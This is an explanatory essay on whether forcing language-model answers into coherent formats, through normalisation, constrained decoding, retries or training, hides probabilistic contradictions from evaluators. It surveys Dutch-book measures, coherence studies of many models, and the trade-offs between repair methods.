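# Does Enforcing Coherent Output Formats Hide Incoherent Beliefs from Evaluators?

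## What does it mean to force answers to be coherent?

People who evaluate large language models often restrict the form an answer may take. They may rescale a model's probability estimates to add up to one, require each reply to fit a fixed template, or, in studies of preferences, accept only a choice between A and B. These restrictions make answers easier to score and compare, but they can also remove contradictions that an evaluator could have taken as a warning.

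Suppose that exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a model gives each a 60% chance when an evaluator asks about them separately. The two figures total 120%, so they cannot both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses this case, with the Democratic and Republican parties as the rivals, to show how a bettor could profit from such a forecaster. A common remedy is normalisation, which divides each figure by the total and here gives each candidate a 50% chance. If the evaluator keeps only the new figures, nobody who reads the record can tell whether the model contradicted itself or answered 50% both times.

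### Dutch books and the size of a contradiction

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, a certain event must have probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows, for example, that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and that if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first. Similarly, preferences are coherent if one consistent ranking could produce them, so preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent.

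Coherence is a property of a set of answers. A probability of 60% for one of two candidates is not incoherent by itself, so an evaluator who never asks about the other candidate will not discover that the two probabilities are inconsistent.

The standard test for coherence treats probabilities as prices, so a forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the candidate wins. The forecaster in the election example would buy both tickets for $1.20, collect one dollar, and lose 20 cents whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. According to a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved one direction in 1955, that coherent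 probabilities are safe from a sure loss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

The "if and only if" matters for evaluation because, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, a model that passes such a test has passed every possible test of coherence on the same answers. The money is only a device for exposing contradictions before anyone knows how the events turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with incoherent probabilities can refuse to bet, and that a generous bookmaker could even reverse the bets and give them a sure gain.

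De Finetti's theorem classifies probabilities as either coherent or incoherent, but assigning 60% to both an event and its complement is plainly a worse contradiction than assigning them 50% and 51%. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) measured the difference by the size of the guaranteed loss, which they divided by the total stake because doubling every bet also doubles the loss. If an event and its complement are each assigned 60%, the guaranteed loss is 0.1 per unit of total stake.

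The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, apply the same idea to language models. They begin by listing the finest outcomes that the questions can tell apart. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, let pᵢ be the probability that the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on that event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Then:

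arbitrage profit = max over stakes b of { min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) }, with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is what the bettor gains in outcome j. The bettor stakes at most one unit in total and chooses the stakes to maximise the gain in the worst outcome. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly and quickly. The maximum is zero when the probabilities are coherent.

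The same number has a second reading, which does not involve betting:

arbitrage profit = min over distributions π of { max over events i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| }

Here π is any probability distribution over the outcomes, and (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability that it gives to event i. The formula finds the coherent set of answers closest to the model's own, measured by the largest single change. To get from the first formula to the second, we replace the worst outcome with the worst probability distribution over outcomes. This doesn't change the result, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest component. The minimax theorem, a standard result, then lets us switch the order so that the distribution is chosen first and the bettor responds to it. The bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the event where the model's answer is furthest from the distribution's. In the election example,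 the nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%, so each answer moves by 0.1, which is also the sure profit.

Limiting the stakes differently gives a different distance. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) caps each bet at one unit instead of capping the total, so the sure loss equals the sum of all the changes, or 0.2 for the two candidates. Paleka and colleagues object to measures that grow in proportion to the gap. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation miss a total of one by the same amount as 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair seems much worse because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance. Their logarithmic measure gives about 0.01 for the first pair and nearly 0.06 for the second. Scores from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

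Contradictions in real answers are usually less obvious than the one about the election. Andrews and Sarkar gave models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range, measured in standard deviations. In their baseline test, they asked each question in a separate session. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1. For the combined range, −1 to 1, it gave 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than the sum of the two parts, 0.7833.

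A bettor can exploit this by buying a third of a ticket on each of the two small ranges and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the return lands in either small range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps the difference, about 0.011 per unit staked, in every case. The smallest change that would make the answers coherent is to raise each of the first two by about 0.011 and lower the third by the same amount.

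None of these three answers looks odd on its own. The incoherence shows only because the researchers asked about the parts as well as the whole. Adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a profit of zero on a handful of questions is weak evidence that answers to other questions would be coherent.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster gives a 100% chance to "the price will more than double" and 0% to "the price will fall". These answers are consistent with each other, but they are neither accurate nor calibrated. Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities are to what happened. It is often measured with the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred,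 0 if not). When a stock falls, the forecaster's 0% gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Calibration requires that events given a 100% chance always happen, events given a 70% chance happen seven times in ten, and so on.

Andrews observes that forecasts can also be calibrated without being coherent. For example, a town's barometer might be low on half of all days, with rain on 80% of those days and 20% of the others. When asked about rain, a forecaster checks the barometer and answers 80% or 20%. When asked about dry weather, the forecaster ignores the barometer and always answers 50%. Both kinds of answer match the long-run frequencies. But on a day with a low barometer, the forecaster gives rain 80% and dry weather 50%, which add up to 130%.

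Incoherent answers must still contain some error, though coherent answers can be wrong too. The correct probabilities are coherent, so a model's answers must be at least as far from them as from the nearest coherent set. The arbitrage profit therefore implies a minimum size for the largest error in the set. If a model gives both candidates 60%, an evaluator can know before election day that it is off by at least ten percentage points on one of them. Rescaling the answers to 50% and 50% reduces that minimum to zero. If the true chances are 90% and 10%, the rescaled answers are still off by forty points, but a reader of the record sees no sign of the error.

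### Where evaluators and developers impose coherence

There are five places where someone can make a model's answers fit together.

1. The question: when Andrews and Sarkar listed all fourteen events about a stock in a single prompt, the incoherence of their main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell almost to zero.
2. Decoding, the step in which software picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's list of candidates: the software can block every token that would break a required format.
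3. Processing after the answer: an evaluator can rescale the numbers, or use a tool such as Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts a model's forecasts by playing them off against its forecasts on related questions.
4. Rejection and retry: software can discard an invalid reply and put the question to the model again until a valid one arrives.
5. Training: Andrews proposes that developers use the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, so that the model learns to give answers that leave a bettor no sure profit.

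The choice among these methods matters because only some leave an original answer to examine. Rescaling and rejection both start from something the model has already written, which the evaluator can save. When the prompt, the decoder or the training enforces coherence, the model may never write the contradictory answers. An evaluator who wants to see them has to ask the questions separately, change the decoding settings or test a version of the model from before the training.

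Rejecting invalid replies can still leave incoherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar accepted a reply only if it had the requested fields and each probability lay between 0 and 1. This enforces one rule of probability but doesn't constrain the relations between answers, which they wanted to measure. Discarding replies without a retry can also bias the results. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three subject areas, and kept a case only if software could read all sixteen replies. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but in one area, a party game called Werewolf, they kept only 63% of the cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If unreadable replies are more common in cases that confuse a model, the remaining cases will make it look more coherent than it is.

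### What "belief" can mean for a language model

The contradictions discussed so far are between answers. Whether these reflect contradictory beliefs depends on what a belief would be in a language model, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

In one sense, a model's belief is a stable state inside the model that helps cause what it writes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists usually mean this when they attribute degrees of confidence to models. Keeling and Street think such states plausibly exist but find the evidence inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a form such a state might take, an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in choosing its output. Researchers search for these tags with probes,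 which are small separate models designed to detect them in a network's internal activity. Early results were fragile. In Herrmann and Levinstein's tests, one type of probe dropped from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

A belief can also be a disposition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of this view to AI agents. In his version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network, and Smolin and Wilder's experiment does something similar. Their sixteen prompts all concerned the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, but some asked for a probability, some for a yes-or-no decision,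 and some for a bet at certain odds. They then checked whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of the replies, could predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time; weaker models did much less well. This is good evidence that strong models have something like a steady degree of confidence about a given fact. The experiment does not test whether the numbers for different but related facts fit together, which they failed to do in the stock forecasts.

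Finally, a model may put its answer together on the spot. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. This suggests that the model forms the reported probability partly as it reasons, but not entirely, because replies that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict replies that followed another.

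Some philosophers hold that coherence is a condition of having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state in a model should be accurate on matters the model ought to know, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They expect the state to persist when the wording changes and to obey the rules of probability at least roughly, but they don't require perfection, since people fall short of it too. They cite Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who held that an interpreter cannot attribute any beliefs to a creature without some coherence among them.

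If this view is right, a badly contradictory set of answers may be a sign that the model has no belief on the matter, rather than incoherent beliefs. An evaluator who repairs the answers would then be adding one of the features that observers use to recognise belief. Repaired output would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which applies to the model's internal states. They also warn that coherence is too weak to identify beliefs without the other standards, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks the truth.

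In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise the prior question of whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. They suggest that a model trained only to predict text may be closer to the toaster, because its internal states serve their purpose if they help predict the next word, whether or not they are true. In their view, further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth part of that purpose. Most chatbots people use have had some further training, but it is hard to judge from outside how strongly it rewards truth.

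The experiments on coherence cannot settle these disputes, because they record answers, and answers depend on more than the model. Keeling and Street give the example of top-p, a decoding setting that limits the choice of the next token to the most probable candidates. Raising it from near zero to near one makes a model's answers go from almost identical each time to more varied, without changing anything inside the model. Andrews and Sarkar similarly describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to "true" beliefs. An evaluator can still observe and check a model's stated beliefs, meaning the probabilities it reports, and a contradiction between two of them is a fact about the output regardless of what produced it. In the same way, a reader who finds two birth years for one person in an encyclopedia learns that at least one is wrong, even though the encyclopedia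 has no beliefs.

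## How often do models contradict themselves, and do contradictions predict errors?

A constraint can hide a contradiction only if the model would otherwise have produced one. How often models contradict themselves depends heavily on the questions. The newest models nearly always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, but many still break rules that connect several answers. Models that contradict themselves more also tend to be less accurate, although we can't tell from this which of their answers are wrong.

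### Contradictions in stock forecasts

The cleanest way to look for contradictions is to ask each related question in its own session, so that the model cannot see its other answers (separate elicitation). Andrews and Sarkar used this method for their stock forecasts because users often ask a model related questions in unconnected conversations. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges can be combined into fourteen events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about all fourteen for each of 100 "stock-days" (one stock on one date), without naming the company.

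None of the fifteen models was fully coherent. The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits correspond to answers 0.2 and 20 percentage points away from the nearest coherent ones. Newer and more capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between, so coherence on this test does not simply rise with general ability.

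The average for GPT-OSS-120B is small, but the profit reached 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 1% on six. Rounding cannot explain this, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places, which could create a profit of 0.005% at most. Chance variation doesn't explain much either, because the model mostly repeated the same contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Averaging the five replies made the forecasts only slightly more coherent.

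More contradictions appeared when the events were more closely related. In one experiment, the prompt showed the returns of two stocks, and the researchers asked about each stock alone and about sixteen joint events, such as a small rise in stock A together with a sharp fall in stock B. Including the joint events raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline figure itself. Some increase was likely anyway because there were more questions.

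Andrews and Sarkar therefore ran another comparison in which every set had eight questions, four about the ranges for stock A and four about joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events paired one range for stock A with every possible range for stock B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that one range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event involved a different range for stock A, so this constraint didn't apply. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets. A similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.002. The linked sets contain an extra equation that the answers can violate, which exposes errors that the dispersed sets miss, so the higher profit doesn't have to mean that the model reasoned worse about linked events.

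The researchers also inserted a short note from the user that arguably should not affect the forecast. Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of around ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a statistically significant effect. The largest effects came from a user who felt optimistic and from one whose "gut" put the probability at around 70%. Those two notes might carry some information about the stock, but a model that took them seriously should still give coherent answers. Anchoring may explain the incoherence, since the same note accompanied all fourteen questions, including pairs of opposites. If the 70% figure pulls every answer towards it, the probabilities that the return will and will not fall in a given range both move towards 70%, and their total moves towards 140%.

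Adding relevant information to the prompt had mixed effects on coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. When asked to count those frequencies itself, start from them and then apply its judgment, the model became much less coherent. Adding the company's name or a recent headline also made it less coherent. These experiments cover one model and one kind of forecast, but they suggest that an evaluator who tests a model with a prompt without such details may find fewer contradictions than the model's users would.

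Because the method doesn't need outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar also applied it to questions that nobody can score yet. They asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and the profit was three to four times the baseline.

### Simple rules and harder ones

In research on other subjects, the result depends on which rule of probability the evaluator checks. In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other. Then they combined the answers into sums that should equal zero.

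All four models deviated from zero, and the larger models deviated less. The deviations followed a pattern that psychologists know from experiments on people. Sums with more added than subtracted terms, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), tended to come out too high. Sums with equal numbers of each, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), stayed closer to zero. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each stated probability is a compromise between an underlying estimate and 50%:

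stated probability = w × p + (1 − w) × 0.5

Here p is the underlying estimate, which is coherent, and w is the weight it receives, between 0 and 1. If w is 0.8 and the underlying estimates are 30% for A, 20% for B without A, and 50% for A or B, the model would state 34%, 26% and 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but they total 60%, which is ten points too many. In a check with two added and two subtracted terms, the pull towards 50% cancels out, so the answers pass even though the individual answers have shifted.

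The same arithmetic applies to an event and its opposite. Underlying probabilities of 30% and 70% become 34% and 66%, which still add up to 100%, so a model could pass this check every time while distorting nearly all of its answers.

When GPT-5 estimated Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning the same state in the 2020 election, the two figures added up to almost exactly 100%. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares the model's answers to 78 questions about which states each candidate would win with those of 553 Americans who answered the same questions shortly before the vote. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, with instructions to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. The chances that people gave to Biden and Trump in the same state missed a total of 100% by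 25 percentage points on average, compared with 0.004 points for GPT-5.

The model did less well on combinations. "Trump wins Ohio and Missouri" cannot be more likely than "Trump wins Ohio", but 18.8% of GPT-5's answers about two events together broke this rule, compared with 58.5% for the human participants. GPT-5's errors were also milder, since it hardly ever rated a combination as more likely than both of its parts, which people often did.

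GPT-5 wasn't simply hedging, since on average it rated Trump 84 points more likely than Biden to win Montana and 39 points less likely to win Michigan. But its perfect totals may be partly due to the procedure, which did not elicit each answer separately. To imitate human short-term memory, the researchers let the model see its last seven questions and answers. They also began with the six questions that each asked about one candidate in one state. When the model reached the second question about Ohio, for example, it could still see its answer to the first and subtract that from 100. By the eighth question about a combination, it could no longer see any of its single-state answers. This might explain why its answers were so consistent for opposite outcomes but not for combinations. Imannezhad and colleagues expect that the memory limit made little difference, but they did not vary it.

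More recent models can match such totals without seeing their earlier answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and put every question in a separate call. When a list of possibilities covered every case, each model's probabilities for them typically came within two percentage points of 100%. Several of the models had more trouble with the law of total probability:

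P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over every possible circumstance z

According to this law, the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. In one of Potash's problems, several news sources, some careful and some careless, report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge the sources by their records. The correct calculation gives a 25.8% chance that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked each model for the overall chance and, in separate calls, for each component. He then compared the direct answer with the one the components implied.

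For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Potash measured the gap mainly in log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Near 50%, a gap of 0.37 is about nine percentage points. All seven models did very well when the prompt supplied every number and the problem was a routine calculation. The gaps grew when the evidence came in words such as "usually", and when a claim had several parts that different sources had reported on.

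Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings to distinguish lasting contradictions from unstable answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gap varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several replies would remove most of it. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but around a persistent gap, so asking it again would not resolve the contradiction.

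*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf et al., 2026) found widespread violations of the same law when leading models made estimates about populations. The researchers split a population into two groups, split each group again, and so on, then compared the model's estimate for the whole population with the weighted average of its estimates for the groups.

Models also contradict themselves in how confident they are about facts. A model should be at least as confident answering "Where was Mary Shelley born?" as "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", because the first question is easier: it supplies a step that the model would otherwise have to work out. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on pairs like this, as part of a set of tests called CoherenceBench. The model was less confident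 about the easier question 31% of the time.

That figure depends on how the researchers measured confidence. They asked the model each question sixteen times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as its confidence. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the violation rate fell to 4.9%, but only because the model said it was almost certain nearly every time. The model also often gave several incompatible answers to the same question in different replies, and its stated confidence in them added up to roughly 600%, when the total should be at most 100%.

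Sixteen replies give only a rough estimate of confidence, so chance probably accounts for some of the 31%. The method also assumes that the variation between a model's replies reflects how uncertain it is. Matta and colleagues accept that a violation may mean this assumption is false rather than that the model's confidence is incoherent.

### Do less coherent models make worse forecasts?

Testing whether contradictions go with errors requires questions with known answers. Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and added 1,000 that software had generated from news articles. All concerned events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o turned the questions into sets with known logical relations. The researchers then put each question in a set separately to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, testing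 several both with and without written reasoning.

Failures were common. o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites in 58% of the question sets from forecasting sites. A set counted as a failure if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning. But o1-mini also failed 56% of the time when the two questions were the same question reworded, so unstable answers may have caused much of the problem.

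The table shows how closely violations of each of the ten rules correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A correlation near 1 means forecasters who broke the rule more were also less accurate, and a negative one means they were more accurate. The first number in each pair uses the researchers' logarithmic measure of arbitrage profit. The second uses a statistical measure based on how far the answers differ from those of a coherent forecaster with some random noise.

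| Rule | What coherent answers must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 / 0.67 | −0.36 / −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
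| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.71 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 / 0.24 | −0.24 / −0.31 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
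| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 / 0.77 | −0.11 / 0.06 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.66 |

The two conditional rules were the most reliable guides to accuracy. The rule about opposites worked moderately well on questions from forecasting sites but not at all on news questions, where forecasters who broke it more were slightly more accurate. The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. For expected evidence (the law of total probability with two circumstances), the same answers to the forecasting-site questions gave a correlation of 0.20 under one measure and 0.77 under another. With at most fourteen forecasters behind each correlation, 0.20 cannot be distinguished from zero.

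A forecaster can satisfy some of the rules without knowing anything, which may explain the differences between them. Paleka and colleagues mention that answering 50% to every question passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It also passes the "consequence", "and-or", "and" and "or" checks. It fails only three of the ten, the two conditional rules and "but". The conditional rule, for example, would require 50% × 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, these three rules also tracked accuracy best by the profit measure. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere in the table, though, and could be a coincidence.

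Better models may also simply be better at everything, including coherence. Paleka and colleagues compared their results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models' error rates on MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The ten checks combined correlated more strongly with Brier scores by both measures, but the advantage was modest by the profit measure.

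Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in their stock forecasts. They ranked the fifteen models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of almost 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Coherence could therefore help evaluators compare models whose accuracy looks about the same. However, some models had training data from after the forecast dates, which may have affected their Brier scores.

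A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models does not show which of one model's answers are wrong. An evaluator who knows that Mistral Small is far less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B has a reason to trust it less in general, but Mistral Small's worst forecasts could still be on days when its answers were coherent.

### Do contradictions point to the wrong answers?

Potash tested seven models on problems with exact solutions, so he could measure the error in each direct answer and compare it with the gap between that answer and the one implied by the model's other answers. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average error was 0.41 in log-odds when the gap was at most 0.1, and 1.68 when the gap was more than 0.5. For a true probability of 50%, those errors correspond to about 10 and 34 percentage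 points.

This is better evidence that contradictions are a useful warning, but part of the correlation is mathematically inevitable, because a direct answer and an implied answer that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Difficulty probably explains another part. Gaps and errors were both small on problems that supplied every number and larger on problems with verbal evidence, so the correlation might be weaker among questions of equal difficulty. The most coherent models also gave Potash few large gaps to analyze. Out of 130 comparisons for each model, GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 had four.

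Models' confidence in competing answers to the same question provides similar evidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that the coherence of these confidence levels correlates with whether the model's answer is correct.

A contradiction shows that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but not which one. In one of Potash's problems, models used a table of 300 batteries from two production lines to estimate how likely a random battery from either line would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is exactly the share of batteries technicians had charged slowly that did so. This was too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, whose slow-charged batteries did much better. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions implied the correct result, 60.5%. An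 evaluator can find the mistake here because the table gives the correct answer to every component question, but no such table exists for a forecast about a real election.

When a model's direct answer contradicts the answer implied by its other estimates, neither is always more accurate. Wolf and colleagues found that estimates for a whole population were often closer to human data when they were built up from a model's estimates for small groups. They call this the "macro fallacy" and conclude that models have information about the groups that they do not reliably use when answering about the whole. Potash's results are less consistent. When the gap between the direct and implied answers was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all comparisons, including those with small gaps, the implied answer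 was better less than half the time for every model. An evaluator who resolved contradictions by always trusting the components would therefore improve some models' answers and make others worse.

### Errors without contradictions

A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself. In the problem about the textile plant, suppose a model is certain that the Vigoum Gazette is careful, and otherwise reasons correctly. It gives the plant an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful, a 37.4% chance if it is careless, and an 11.4% chance overall. These answers obey the law of total probability, since 1 × 0.114 + 0 × 0.374 = 0.114. But the overall figure is 19 percentage points too low, and comparing the answers with each other would not reveal the error.

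Potash's data contain milder cases, in which the direct and implied answers nearly agreed but the models' average errors were still between 0.21 and 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly five to ten percentage points near the middle of the scale. Some of this error comes from problems with verbal evidence, where the "correct" answer depends on what number a word like "usually" stands for, so a model can reason well and still miss the official answer.

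Extreme confidence hides errors as effectively as answering 50% to everything. If a model claims to be 100% sure of each step in an argument and of the conclusion, the probabilities multiply correctly. This is why the Qwen model in Matta and colleagues' tests looked fairly coherent on two-step questions when it stated its own confidence. That stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The share of agreeing replies was much better at this even though it produced more violations, so a measure with fewer contradictions can be less informative.

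A model can also be wrong when it agrees with itself while checking its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested whether ten leading models applied each of 491 concepts in the same way when they wrote an answer and when they later evaluated it. In a clinical test based on mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models were also more vulnerable to mistakes. This is a correlation among ten models, so it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. One possible explanation is that a model that misunderstands a concept in the same way both times will approve its own error.

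## What is lost when probabilities are normalised or made monotone?

Normalisation keeps the ratios between a model's answers but discards their total. Suppose an evaluator believes that one of three candidates must win an election, and asks about each in a separate session. One model gives every candidate a 90% chance, while another gives every candidate 5%. After normalisation, both records show a third for each candidate. The original totals, 270% and 15%, suggest different problems. The first model seems to give a high probability to almost any candidate it is asked about. The second gives all three a low probability, perhaps because it puts most of the probability on someone missing from the evaluator's list.

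*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tests a method in which a model spreads 100% over the possible answers to a question, including "None of the above". Removing that option lowered performance on every measure, especially for smaller models. The researchers explain that a model can't list every alternative before it normalises, so the confidence it assigns becomes unreasonable. A total of 15% for three named candidates may also be a sign that options are missing, and dividing by the total removes that sign.

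To keep the original answers recoverable, an evaluator only needs to save their total alongside the normalised figures. Multiplying each figure by that total gives the original answer.

### Different repairs give different answers

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 50%. Normalisation divides both answers by their sum, 1.2, which gives 58.3% and 41.7% and preserves their 7 to 5 ratio. Another common repair, the nearest-point method, finds the coherent answers with the smallest sum of squared changes. It takes ten percentage points off each answer, which gives 60% and 40% and preserves the 20-point difference.

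The choice of repair can affect the accuracy score. If the event happens, the original answers have an average Brier score of 0.170. The nearest-point method improves this to 0.160, but division worsens it slightly to 0.174. If the event doesn't happen, both repairs improve on the original score of 0.370, to 0.360 with the nearest-point method and 0.340 with division. Of the two, only the nearest-point method is guaranteed never to worsen the Brier score.

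With more than two options, one method can give an option zero probability while another does not. If a model states chances of 80%, 50% and 5% for three competing options, division gives about 59%, 37% and 4%. The nearest-point method gives 65%, 35% and 0%, because subtracting the same amount from all three would push the third below zero. A reader who sees only the 0% might conclude that the model had ruled out the third option.

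Which repair gets closer to a model's underlying estimates, if it has any, depends on how the error arose. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that models pull every probability towards 50%. If the underlying estimates for three rival outcomes are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model gives them a weight of 0.8 and 50% a weight of 0.2, it will state 66%, 26% and 18%, which total 110%. Dividing each answer by the total gives about 60%, 24% and 16%, and the nearest-point method gives about 63%, 23% and 15%. Neither recovers the original estimates. To do that, an evaluator would have to subtract ten points from each answer and then divide by 0.8, but they would need to know the cause of the error to choose that formula.

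### Putting answers in order

Probabilities that aren't monotone need a different kind of repair. A model might give a 50% chance that a quantity will exceed 10, a 60% chance that it will exceed 20, and a 20% chance that it will exceed 30. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, because anything above 20 is also above 10.

Isotonic regression fixes this by averaging. When two neighbouring answers are in the wrong order, its standard algorithm, "pool adjacent violators", replaces each with their average. If the new average conflicts with the answer before it, the algorithm adds that answer to the group and averages again. In this example, one step gives 55%, 55% and 20%. With 45%, 40% and 60%, the algorithm would first average the last two to 50%, which is higher than 45%, so it would then average all three to about 48%. The result is always the monotone sequence with the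 smallest sum of squared changes.

Sorting is simpler. It keeps the same three numbers and puts them in the required order, which gives 60%, 50% and 20%.

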